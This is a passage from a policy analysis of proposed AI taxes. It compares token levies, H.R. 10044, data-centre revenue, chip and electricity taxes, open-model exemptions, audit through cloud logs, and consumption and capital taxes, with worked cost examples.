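Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, but only 26% when they receive 30%. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of models and machines, higher tax rates on wages cannot make up the difference.

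Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to tax tokens because AI companies already count them to bill their largest customers. According to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, he also prefers a tax on use to one on profits because layoffs may come before AI companies make any profit. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion.

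### Four proposals

The investor Mark Cuban suggested a levy of under 50 cents per million tokens that would exempt open-source and locally run models. Other proposals would charge a percentage. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would willingly pay 10% on its token use, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested 3% of AI companies' revenue. Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, would tax both revenue and the value of tokens.

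The table shows what a seller would owe on a million tokens at two prices. It uses the upper limit of Cuban's levy and ignores his exemption.

| Proposal | Tax | Owed on a $5 sale | Owed on a $1 sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban | Up to 50 cents per million tokens | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Weinberg | 10% of the bill | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Amodei | 3% of revenue | $0.15 | $0.03 |
| H.R. 10044 | The larger of 2% of token value and 3% of revenue, at the starting rates | $0.15 | $0.03 |

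Cuban's and Weinberg's taxes are equal on the expensive model, but Cuban's is five times as large on the cheap one. Hosts of open models usually charge less than closed developers, so a fixed levy without an exemption would burden open models most.

Rates of 3% or 10% are too low to cancel the tax advantage that software has over wages. Suppose a firm replaces an employee paid $60,000 with $6,000 of model use. It saves $4,590 in payroll tax and owes $180 at 3%, or $600 at 10%. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warned that a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". They expect it to slow the adoption of AI without raising enough to fix the national debt. Casar wants the money for a jobs programme, which is a more modest aim. A 3% tax on all of Anthropic's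 revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised $489 million, enough to pay about 9,800 people $50,000 each for a year.

### How H.R. 10044 would work

Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026 with Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. It would tax companies that develop a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT or Kimi. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), it would also tax companies that sell access to one, so a host could be taxed even if someone else trained the model. The legislation tracker PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, also includes companies that modify such models and mentions exclusions for some research and non-profit use.

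Each company would pay the larger of two amounts: 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes, or 3% of what it earns from AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies. Counting those dealings makes it harder for a developer to reduce its tax by selling tokens cheaply to its own subsidiary.

For a company that sells all its tokens at the market price, the 3% revenue calculation always gives the larger amount. The 2% token calculation gives more when the tokens a company gives away or uses itself are worth more than half as much as those it sells. Suppose a developer sells tokens worth $100 million and uses tokens worth another $30 million internally. The token calculation gives $2.6 million and the revenue calculation $3 million, so the developer owes $3 million. If its internal use were worth $100 million, the token calculation would give $4 million, and it would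 owe that instead.

This depends on the word "processes", which comes from PRIA. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, instead describes a tax on the value of the tokens companies sell. A tax on sold tokens alone would exclude free and internal use, and the 2% calculation would rarely matter.

Unsold tokens have no price, so someone has to estimate their market value. This is easier for an open model than for most private ones, because a tax office can look up what hosting companies charge to run the same weights. The estimate is harder once a firm has trained the model further on its own documents, because nobody else sells that version.

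Both rates rise with unemployment, as measured by the US government's U-4 rate, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none. The starting rates apply while U-4 is 5% or lower.

Casar's office says that a company deploying an open-weight model would pay the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. If an American insurer ran Kimi on its own servers, the insurer might owe tax, but Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would not. This partly exempts open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model would owe tax however its customers used it.

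The workforce test would be hard to apply. One accountancy firm dismisses a bookkeeper after installing an open model, a second does not replace a bookkeeper who retires, and a third takes on more clients without hiring. All three spend less on labour than they otherwise would have, but only the dismissal leaves clear evidence. The tax office would also need to know how much each firm used the model, and the firms would have an incentive to under-report it.

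The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees, and PRIA lists one other supporter, Ro Khanna, who joined two weeks later. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Casar would have to introduce it again. In May, Common Dreams described such action as a long shot while Donald Trump and the Republicans controlled the federal government. Even if the new Congress passed the bill, Trump could veto it until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

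### Why tokens are a poor unit

Unlike a litre of petrol, a token is not a standard unit, because each developer chooses its own tokenizer. If one model splits a contract into 10,000 tokens and another splits it into 13,000, a fixed levy per token would make the tax on reading that contract 30% higher with the second model. Token counts also vary between languages, so speakers of some languages would pay more tax for the same request.

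Models also differ in how many tokens they need to finish a job. Kimi K3 used more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests, so under a fixed levy per token, K3's users would pay more tax for the same work.

A fixed levy adds proportionally more to the price of cheaper models. Fifty cents adds 1% to the $50 that Anthropic charged for a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5, and 76% to DeepSeek's off-peak price of 66 cents for V4-Flash. If the price of a given level of ability kept falling at the pace Mozilla found, a $5 price would drop to 31 cents in two and a half years, less than the levy. Legislators would have to keep lowering the levy to stop it from exceeding the price.

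A percentage tax adjusts by itself, because it falls along with the price. But as AI gets cheaper, the government collects less for each task, even if each task replaces as much human work as before.

Irwin and colleagues accept that tokens are not a standard unit and propose different rates for different model families and languages. They worry less about tokenizers, because a token tax would encourage developers to use fewer tokens and save energy. But a developer could also lower the count by cutting text into larger pieces, which doesn't necessarily reduce the work. Irwin and colleagues still prefer taxing tokens to taxing units of computing, because a developer that halved the computing behind an answer would halve its computing tax while displacing as much human labour as before.

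Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, chose another unit. His Make AI Work for Americans Act, from September 2026, would tax AI use, digital advertising and excess profits, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Leahey (2026) points out that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. This avoids the differences between tokenizers, but the size of a file is a poor measure of the work a model does with it. A novel takes up about 500 kilobytes as plain text, or 50 units, while a two-megabyte photograph takes up 200 units. If the tax counted what users send in, asking a model to name the bird in that photograph would be taxed four times as much as asking it to analyse the novel.

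### Collecting the tax through cloud companies

Irwin and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for collecting a token tax. The developer would pay a percentage of its token bill, such as 10%. Cloud companies would keep the records, since they run models on developers' behalf and already log how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. The cloud company would check the developer's token count in up to three stages, then tell the government how much tax is due.

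It would begin with a black-box audit, comparing the developer's figures with its own logs without looking inside the model. A dishonest developer could mislead it in several ways. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one valid way, and the developer could report the version with the fewest. It could also secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one it claims to use. Many models also generate reasoning tokens before answering, which neither the customer nor the auditor sees.

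If the cloud company cannot determine the token count from the logs, it would apply a norm rate, which charges for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses. Irwin and colleagues took the idea from the way Norway limits tax evasion. If similar models average 2,000 tokens per answer, a developer that reports 1,200 would still pay for 2,000. A developer whose model really did use only 1,200 would overpay unless it could prove its count.

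That proof would come from a white-box audit, in which the developer shows outside auditors how its system generates answers. Companies dislike this because it exposes trade secrets, so Irwin and colleagues want it only as a last resort. But they concede that neither black-box audits nor norm rates work yet, so a government that introduced the tax today would have to start with white-box audits.

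Much of this apparatus may be unnecessary for a percentage tax. If the developer owes 10% of what it bills, the tax office needs its invoices, as it does for an ordinary sales tax. If a developer charges customers for 12 million tokens but declares 8 million, its accounts won't match its customers', and auditors already know how to look for such mismatches. Token counts matter much more for a fixed levy per token, or for a bill like Casar's that might tax tokens nobody sold.

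The company that keeps the records may also be the one that owes the tax. Google, for example, runs Gemini in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company can check its figures. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a company that both develops and hosts a model, but its logs would not be independent evidence.

Irwin and colleagues admit a larger gap. A firm can avoid the tax by running an open model on its own hardware, where no cloud company keeps records. They suggest research into an international register of advanced GPUs and into secure hardware that could report how a chip is being used. A register might find a firm with a rack of Nvidia B300s, but it would do little about a model that fits on a laptop.

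### The business exemption

The gap would matter less under their own rules, which would tax only final consumption. A business that uses AI to produce something else would owe nothing, as with a chatbot sold by one business to another. This is meant to avoid taxing the same work repeatedly. Otherwise, if an accountancy firm paid tax on the tokens behind a report, and a bank paid tax again on the AI service that includes the report, the total tax would depend on how many companies handled the work.

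Most of the self-hosting in earlier examples would therefore be exempt. The accountants who summarise contracts use AI for their business, so they would be exempt whether they buy from Anthropic, pay a host or run a model in the office. The tax evader that Irwin and colleagues describe, a company with an open model on its own servers, would owe tax only if it used the model to serve consumers. It would then have customers and invoices, and the government could tax the service it sells.

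But the business exemption also removes much of the reason for the tax. Irwin and colleagues want to stop the tax system from favouring software over employees, yet the exemption covers the employers who choose between the two. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI agents would owe nothing on the agents' tokens, while someone planning a holiday with a chatbot would pay. The tax could still raise money from consumers to help people who lose their jobs, but it would do little to discourage employers from replacing staff with AI.

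They would tax only AI companies with revenue above some threshold, to protect small and medium-sized firms, but this exemption opens another gap. Even a modest threshold could exempt many independent hosts, including SiliconFlow, which has revenue of about $7.7 million. The tax would then give customers a reason to buy Kimi from a small host instead of Microsoft or Amazon, and give large hosts a reason to split into smaller companies.

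H.R. 10044 would cover business use, and it singles out deployments of open models that reduce workforce costs. It is therefore better suited to discouraging layoffs than a tax that exempts businesses. But it depends on finding self-hosted use, which would mostly not matter under a business exemption.

### The same work by three routes

Suppose business use of AI is taxable and a large company uses 100 billion tokens a year. The company can pay a closed developer $5 per million tokens, or pay a host $1 per million for an open model. It can also run the open model itself for $120,000 a year. That is roughly the annual cost of an eight-GPU server if the purchase price is spread over four years, including electricity but no extra staff. A tax office would value the self-hosted tokens at the host's price.

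| | Closed developer | Host | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $500,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Tax under a 50-cent levy | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Tax under a 10% surcharge | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tax at 2% of token value | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

These figures assume that the tax covers open models and that the government collects it. If open models are exempt, the tax in the last two columns is zero. Under H.R. 10044, the sellers would normally owe the 3% revenue tax instead, which comes to $15,000 for the closed developer and $3,000 for the host.

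Before any tax, the closed model costs $400,000 a year more than the hosted one. The company pays the difference only if the closed model's extra quality is worth at least that much to it. If sellers pass the whole tax on to customers, the difference changes as follows.

| Tax | Extra cost of the closed model if open models are covered | Extra cost if open models are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $400,000 |
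| 50-cent levy | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| 10% surcharge | $440,000 | $450,000 |
| 2% tax | $408,000 | $410,000 |

The tax makes the company switch only if the value it places on the closed model's extra quality falls between the old cost difference and the new one. A company that values the extra quality at $430,000 would keep the closed model under a fixed levy that covers everyone, but would switch if the levy exempted open models. Under the 10% surcharge, it would switch whether or not open models were exempt. At 2%, only a company that was already almost indifferent would switch.

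Few customers are likely to be that close to switching. The closed model already costs five times as much, and anyone who still pays for it probably has strong reasons. The tax would matter more when two models are close in both price and quality.

The choice between a host and self-hosting is more sensitive to tax. If the government taxes hosts but cannot collect from self-hosters, the 50-cent levy raises the cost of using a host to $150,000, and the company saves $30,000 by running the model itself. Under the 10% surcharge, the host costs $110,000 and the company stays. Self-hosting in this example costs 20% more than the host before tax, so any percentage tax above 20% would make the company move. The government would then lose the revenue, and society would bear the higher cost of self-hosting.

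### Who pays when open models are exempt

Sellers may not be able to pass the whole tax on, but they can in the earlier price-ceiling example if the tax applies to both the host and the closed developer. The host charged $3 per million tokens, and the closed developer could charge at most $7. A 50-cent tax raises those figures to $3.50 and $7.50. The closed developer can still keep $7 after tax, so the customer pays the tax.

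If open models are exempt, the host still charges $3 and the ceiling stays at $7. A closed developer already charging $7 has to pay the levy out of its margin and keeps $6.50. An exemption can therefore shift the tax from customers to the closed developer, which is what people who want to tax the largest AI companies usually intend. This works only where an open model is good enough to limit the closed model's price. Developers can pass on more of the tax for the newest models, which some customers value far more highly.

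### Should open models be exempt?

The practical argument for exempting open-weight models is that a government cannot reliably tax users who run them on their own machines. Taxing only the companies that host the models would push large users to run the models themselves, while exempting hosted and self-hosted use alike would let users choose on cost and convenience. An exemption would also spare researchers and small firms the paperwork of counting their own tokens, and preserve the cheap alternatives that limit what closed developers can charge.

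However, a company that replaces ten clerks with Kimi displaces as many people as one that uses Claude instead. Many sellers of open models are also easy to tax because they issue invoices, just as closed developers do. Large hosts such as Microsoft and Amazon have little need for relief from paperwork.

The revenue lost by exempting open models depends on the type of tax. Mozilla estimates that they account for about 4% of AI revenue, so exempting them from a percentage tax on sales would lose roughly 4% of receipts. A fixed levy raises money in proportion to tokens, and estimates of open models' share of use range from 20% to a third. Exempting them from a fixed levy could therefore lose up to a third of receipts, though a government could not have collected all of that from self-hosters anyway. Cuban combined an exemption with a fixed levy. The exemption loses the most revenue under that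 kind of tax, but it also gives open models the most relief, because 50 cents is such a large part of their price.

Either loss could grow, because the exemption would attract users and sellers to exempt models. Companies would also argue over what counts as open. If the exemption covered any model built on open weights, Cursor would pay no tax on Composer, a closed model that is built on Kimi and competes directly with Claude. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, so the same service could have gone from taxable to exempt when the weights were published. An exemption for models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open source" would cover almost none of the well-known releases.

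A low percentage tax on every seller, including hosts, seems better than a broad exemption or a fixed levy. It would not cover self-hosting, but at 2% the company in the example would save only $2,000 a year by leaving its host, and leaving would cost $20,000. A tax this low would also do very little to slow automation, but a rate high enough to influence hiring would give large users a strong reason to run open models themselves.

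### Would the tax favour foreign suppliers?

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so an American exemption for open models would give those companies an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. In the example, the closed model already costs $400,000 more than the open one before any tax. Exempting the open model would widen that gap by only $10,000 under a 10% surcharge and by $50,000 under a 50-cent levy. Moonshot may earn nothing when an American company runs Kimi on its own machines, so China would mostly gain influence over which models people build on.

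If the tax applied only to American sellers, customers could avoid it by buying tokens over the internet from a company in China or Singapore. Irwin and colleagues would therefore tax tokens where the customer is, wherever the servers are. The European Union already has a similar system for value-added tax, in which foreign sellers of digital services register and pay the tax on sales to consumers, while business customers generally declare their own purchases. A small foreign host with no assets in the customer's country could still ignore the rules, and the government would have little means of making it pay.

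Leddy reports a related warning from two American think tanks, the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute, that harsher treatment of data centres would drive them overseas. This objection is weaker against a tax on use, because a company would not avoid the tax by moving its data centre if its American customers' tokens remained taxable.

Outside the United States, the closed developers are mostly foreign. A French token tax that exempted open models would fall largely on American companies and spare Mistral's open models, and the US government might well treat it as discrimination. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and they suggest that countries introduce token taxes together to make retaliation harder. Taxing the hosts of open models at the same rate would also weaken an American claim of discrimination.

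## Which other taxes still reach a self-hosted model?

A tax office cannot easily count the tokens a firm produces on its own machines, but the firm still buys chips, uses electricity, earns profits and sells to customers. Taxes on profits and final consumption reach a self-hosted model best, because the tax office does not need to know that the model exists. Taxes on chips and electricity can reach a large server room but not a laptop. The main American proposals to tax data centres deliberately exclude most small installations.

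In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) sorts the options by who would pay, from data-centre operators to the heirs of rich investors. The table below applies eight of the main options to an American firm that stops paying a closed developer and runs an open model by one of four routes. "Yes" means the government still collects something connected with the firm's use of AI.

| Tax on | Who pays | Record that proves it | Rented cloud | Own servers | Laptop | Foreign host |
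|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing done | Whoever runs the chips | Cloud logs or meters on chips | Yes | Only with meters | No | No |
| Advanced chips | Importer or buyer | Customs and sales records | Yes, through the rent | Yes, at purchase | No | No |
| Data-centre revenue | Operator | Operator's accounts | Yes, unless the operator is small | Mostly no | No | Undecided |
| Data-centre electricity | Operator | Electricity meter | Yes, at large sites | Only at large sites | No | No |
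| Company profits | Any profitable company | Company accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the user's profit |
| Final consumption | Consumers, through sellers | Sales invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the firm sells to consumers | Yes |
| Capital gains | Investors who sell shares | Brokers' records | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Shares in AI companies | AI companies and perhaps their suppliers | Share register | Only if the tax covers the cloud company | No | No | No |

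### Computing and chips

A tax on computing would probably count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps in a model's calculations. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token and needs roughly two operations per weight, so an 11,000-token contract summary takes about 2.3 quadrillion operations. Irwin and colleagues accept that FLOPs may be easier to audit than tokens. A cloud company could estimate them from the hours its chips were busy, but when a firm runs the model on its own server, nobody outside the firm has that record.

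A government could instead tax the computing used for training. A firm that downloads a finished model does no training, so only the developer would pay. An American tax would collect nothing from training that Moonshot did in China. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel add that such a tax would discourage work that improves models and would raise less as training became more efficient.

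A tax on chips is easier to collect. A few companies, led by Nvidia, sell nearly all advanced AI chips, and customs officers already record imports. The same chips can run Claude or a private copy of Kimi, so the tax covers both open and closed models.

A chip tax set at 10% of a server's price would add about $41,500 to Exxact's $414,755 machine, or $10,400 a year over four years. A company that processes 100 billion tokens a year on that server would pay about 10 cents in tax per million tokens. A host that processes five times as many tokens on the same server would pay about 2 cents. A chip tax therefore gives companies a reason to stay with a host, unlike a token tax that misses private servers, which encourages them to run their own.

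The tax would miss chips that companies already own and chips in other countries. It would also miss most laptops if it covered only advanced data-centre chips. Extending it to every chip that can run a 27-billion-weight model would also cover graphics cards that people buy for games.

### Chip registers and privacy

Unlike a one-off tax at the border, a yearly tax on chips would require a list of chip owners. The international GPU register that Irwin and colleagues want to study could supply that list, though its proposers designed it to track who could train or run frontier models. Irwin and colleagues also mention secure hardware, which would use trusted execution environments. These are sealed areas of a chip that can sign a statement about the code they ran, and the machine's owner cannot alter that statement. A chip might use such an environment to certify how many hours it had spent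 running a model.

How much privacy owners lose depends on how much the tax office needs to know. A register of owners would show that a newspaper has a server with eight B300s. A record of hours would also show when its staff were working hardest, perhaps just before a major investigation. The office would need to know which model the newspaper was running if it charged different rates for different models. None of this would require reading prompts, but a leak could still reveal a good deal about a company's plans, and a hostile government could use the register to find its critics' machines.

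Irwin and colleagues treat confidentiality as an unsolved research problem. A flat yearly fee per chip, like a vehicle tax, would avoid the most intrusive monitoring because it ignores use. But it would charge an idle chip as much as a busy one, and small graphics cards would still be a problem, because registering every household that owns a capable gaming computer is much harder than registering a few thousand data centres.

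### Wyden's tax on data-centre revenue

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wants to tax the revenue of data centres in the United States. Under the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), the operator would pay a low single-digit rate. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) announced draft legislation on 23 October.

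The rate has not yet been set. According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), the draft proposes a higher rate for data centres used by hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has separately proposed 10%.

A tax on revenue has a gap when one company owns both the data centre and the model. Google does not bill itself for running Gemini on its own machines, so there is no payment to tax. Wyden's staff would close the gap with "deemed minimum gross receipts". The tax office would add up the year's rent, wages and electricity, part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on this total or its actual receipts, whichever was larger. If the costs came to $10 billion and the margin was 15%, the operator would be taxed on at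 least $11.5 billion. At a rate of 3%, it would owe at least $345 million.

The rule would apply only to the largest companies. The white paper suggests covering operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and data centres that sell more than half their services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. It would exempt a small IT department that serves its own company's workforce, provided the company does not sell AI or cloud services. It would also exempt small local operators unless they sold to a hyperscaler.

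The accountancy firm with a server in its office would therefore owe nothing. If it rented a machine from Amazon, Amazon would owe the tax and could add it to the rent. Small hosts might be exempt, which would give customers a reason to use them.

Larger companies could also escape the tax. Suppose a bank owns $3 billion of data-centre equipment and runs Kimi for its 50,000 employees. It is too large to count as a small IT department, but it sells no data-centre services, so it has no receipts to tax. Under the white paper's suggested thresholds, the deemed minimum would apply only if the bank's spending on data-centre services reached $2 billion a year. Wyden's staff could lower the thresholds, but more companies would then have to calculate revenue they never received.

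The white paper leaves the treatment of foreign data centres for later, but it would require American customers of data centres in space to withhold tax from their payments.

### How a revenue tax affects thin margins

The libertarian Cato Institute objects to taxing revenue because a company can have large sales and little profit. In *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, Michel (2026) uses a hypothetical data centre with revenue of $220 million and a 15% profit margin, or $33 million in profit. A 3% tax on revenue would take $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit. Existing taxes would already take 80% of the profit in Santa Clara County, California, so the new tax would take the rest.

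At a 10% profit margin, the total tax would exceed 100% of profit in four of the twelve places that Michel compares. Gallego's 10% tax alone would take two-thirds of the profit at a 15% margin and all of it at a 10% margin.

A revenue tax takes a larger share of profit from sellers with low margins. This matters for open models because hosts that sell the same weights compete mainly on price. Under a 3% revenue tax, a host with a 10% margin would pay 30% of its profit, while a closed developer with a 50% margin would pay 6%. These figures assume that sellers absorb the tax. When computing is scarce, operators can probably pass some of it on to customers, so Michel's totals are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

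Wyden would also end several tax breaks for data centres, including bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it starts using it rather than over several years. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that a narrower bill from Senator Mark Warner, denying bonus depreciation to AI data centres, would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. Akin, a law firm that advises companies on such legislation, considers these changes politically easier than the revenue tax. Wyden is due to chair the Finance Committee in 2027. Mayer Brown thinks a separate data-centre bill is unlikely to pass, but that Congress could add parts of one to a larger, must-pass bill.

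### Taxing the electricity

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, proposes an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, with larger centres paying more. She argues in *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026) that the tax would fall mainly on the trillion-dollar companies that run most AI data centres. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, urged Wyden's staff to consider an energy tax on top of the revenue tax.

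The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at any data centre with a capacity above 1 megawatt. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the tax would cover power generated on site as well as power from the grid, so an operator could not avoid it by building a gas plant. Leddy reports Salinas' estimate that it would raise $1.76 billion a year.

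An eight-GPU server that draws 15 kilowatts around the clock uses 131,400 kilowatt-hours a year, so the tax on it would be $1,314. A company that processes 100 billion tokens a year on it would pay about 1.3 cents per million tokens, too little to affect its choice of model or supplier. The company would owe nothing if its site stayed below 1 megawatt, which is enough for about 66 such servers, or somewhat fewer once cooling is included. K3 fits on one of these servers, which means many companies could run the best open models without reaching the limit.

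Operators might try to stay below a size limit by dividing their sites. In Wyoming, a legislative committee wants to tax data centres of at least an acre at the higher property-tax rate that applies to factories. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislators Advance Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026) reports that one legislator asked whether a company could put several buildings on a five-acre site and keep each below an acre. Senator Cale Case, who proposed the limit, replied that developers of such large projects would not change their plans to avoid being taxed on an extra two percentage points of their property's value. He is probably right when the extra tax is low, but a higher rate would make splitting a site more attractive.

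### What else a data-centre tax hits

An electricity tax falls on chatbots and weather forecasts alike, because a meter measures only how much power a facility uses. Salinas' bill covers any large facility that mainly contains equipment to process, store or transmit digital information, which includes data centres for video, bank payments and hospital records. It has no exemption for science, so a university supercomputer drawing 5 megawatts all year would owe $438,000. A chip tax would also fall on researchers who use GPUs to study proteins or the climate.

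Both taxes would also apply to training. A closed developer can try to recover the cost through higher prices, but a developer that publishes its weights earns nothing when a company runs them privately. The taxes could therefore discourage open releases, even though neither specifically targets them.

A government could exempt science and ordinary cloud services, but an operator could then describe its AI work as exempt research, and inspectors would need access to logs or software to check. A tax on electricity is appealing partly because the tax office can collect it without knowing what the machines are doing.

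### Can one tax slow AI and pay for its effects?

Gordon and Patel, in their article for the Tax Policy Center, argue that the two aims of an AI tax, slowing AI down and raising money, conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. For example, if companies spend $100 billion a year on AI and a new 10% tax reduces that spending by 2%, the tax raises $9.8 billion. If spending falls by half, the tax raises only $5 billion.

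A tax can both discourage use and raise money, as tobacco taxes do, because a high rate can raise a lot even from reduced use. But companies can avoid a tax on AI spending and keep using AI by moving to private servers. If half of the taxed spending disappears this way, the government loses that revenue without reducing the use of AI or protecting any jobs.

### Chicago's tax on leased computing

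Chicago already has a tax that treats rented and self-run software differently. Its Personal Property Lease Transaction Tax covers what the city calls a nonpossessory computer lease, in which a customer pays to use a provider's computer remotely. The customer owes a percentage of the price, which the provider normally collects.

If the accountancy firm were in Chicago, it would owe the lease tax on a rented cloud server, and probably on a model it used through Anthropic or a host. If it ran Kimi on its own server, it would not owe the lease tax because it would not be leasing anything, though it would have paid sales tax on the machine. The lease tax therefore treats open and closed models alike but favours companies that own their computers.

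Property taxes, by contrast, apply to what a company owns. Some American states and counties tax business equipment every year, as well as land and buildings. In Michel's examples, most of the existing tax burden on data centres comes from taxes on property, equipment and electricity rather than on profits. Where property taxes cover all business equipment, they apply to the accountants' server whether it runs Kimi or a payroll program.

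### Profits, capital gains and the case against special taxes

Suppose an insurer pays a closed developer $500,000 a year and then switches to an open model on its own servers, which costs $120,000 a year. If nothing else changes, its profit rises by $380,000, and it owes another $79,800 at the American corporate tax rate of 21%. The tax office can assess this from the insurer's accounts without knowing which model it uses or whether the model runs on its own servers, a laptop or a foreign host.

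Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates and broad tax bases, argue against special AI taxes in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026). Their strongest argument is that governments can now tax broader bases such as income and consumption. The early United States relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries, and broader taxes became possible as the economy modernised. Bunn and Muresiano therefore see a token tax as a step backwards. They also doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment, because workers' share of national income has stayed roughly stable through a century of labour-saving technology.

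Bunn and Muresiano expect existing taxes to collect part of the gains from AI. Loudoun County in Virginia has already used property tax from data centres to help lower residents' taxes. They also warn against programmes that help only workers displaced by AI. An American scheme for workers who lost their jobs to trade reached few of the people it was meant for, partly because it is hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. The workforce test in Casar's bill would face the same difficulty.

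Their argument is weaker where existing taxes have large gaps. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet's effective federal tax rate was 7.9% and Amazon's 1.4%, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Investors gain as these companies rise in value, but they generally owe tax on those gains only when they sell their shares. If an investor dies holding shares that have risen from $1 million to $1 billion, the heirs can sell them without paying income tax on the $999 million gain, although estate tax may apply. Leddy reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, another think tank, wants to tax such gains as they build up or when the assets pass to heirs.

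Gordon and Patel also want better taxes on income from capital. They cite a study by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, which estimates that AI would leave American federal debt 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP lower after three decades than currently projected. Even in the best case, debt would still rise from 101% of GDP to about 126%. But if the government taxed the gains going to owners of capital at ordinary income-tax rates, debt would fall below its present share of GDP.

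### Consumption before capital

Korinek and Lockwood, whose formula for the limit on labour taxes was discussed earlier, would rely first on taxing consumption. Irwin and colleagues summarise their argument in two stages. In the first, workers receive a much smaller share of income but people still do most of the consuming, so a consumption tax can replace lost revenue from wage taxes. In the second, AI systems both produce and use most resources. Human consumption is then too small a tax base, and the government has to decide how heavily to tax AI capital itself.

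Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes in the first stage because they do not discourage investment. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 10% by investing it for a year. If tax takes 20% of all spending, the person can buy $80 worth of goods now or $88 worth next year, so waiting still earns 10%. A 20% tax on investment income would take $2 of the $10 return, leaving a return of 8%. Over many years, the tax on investment income could lead to fewer data centres and less output from them.

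A value-added tax (VAT), the usual broad tax on consumption outside the United States, works well with open models. Each business charges VAT on its sales and subtracts the VAT it paid to suppliers. Suppose a company sells $1 million of tax advice to households and VAT is 10%. If it buys $200,000 of closed AI services, the developer pays $20,000 and the company pays $80,000. If it instead spends $50,000 on a server and electricity to run an open model, those suppliers pay $5,000 and the company pays $95,000. The government collects $100,000 either way. Using a foreign host would not change the total, because the company could subtract only VAT that somebody had paid.

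A consumption tax misses work that households do for themselves. If a family prepares its tax return with a free model on its laptop instead of buying advice, the government collects VAT only on the laptop and electricity. The tax also leaves the payroll tax on employees in place, so it would make hiring more attractive than using AI only if the government used the revenue to cut taxes on wages.

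A more common objection is that rich people spend a small share of what they gain. Someone who makes $1 billion from AI shares and spends $20 million would pay $4 million under a 20% tax on spending, or 0.4% of the gain. A nurse who spends her whole $60,000 salary would pay 20% of it. The investor would owe more after spending the rest, but until then could use it to buy companies and political influence. Warren therefore wants a wealth tax and higher taxes on capital gains. The government could also return part of the consumption tax to households in equal payments, which would help the nurse but do little about the investor's influence.

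### Taking the tax in shares

*Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, proposes that AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares. Each company would issue new shares to a public fund, so it would not need cash to pay the tax. The fund could vote its shares and receive dividends. A company with 90 million shares would issue another 10 million to give the public 10%. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own a smaller part of the company.

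Open models make it harder to decide who counts as an AI company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz ask whether a programmer who adapts an open-source model for a one-person business should have to hand over part of that business. They suggest taxing only companies that make foundation models, or exempting companies with low revenue. They would also tax chip makers and other suppliers that earn more than a set share of their revenue from AI companies. They would require large buyers of AI services to report their purchases, to help find AI companies that hide what they do. But a business that downloads Kimi for free would have no purchase to report.

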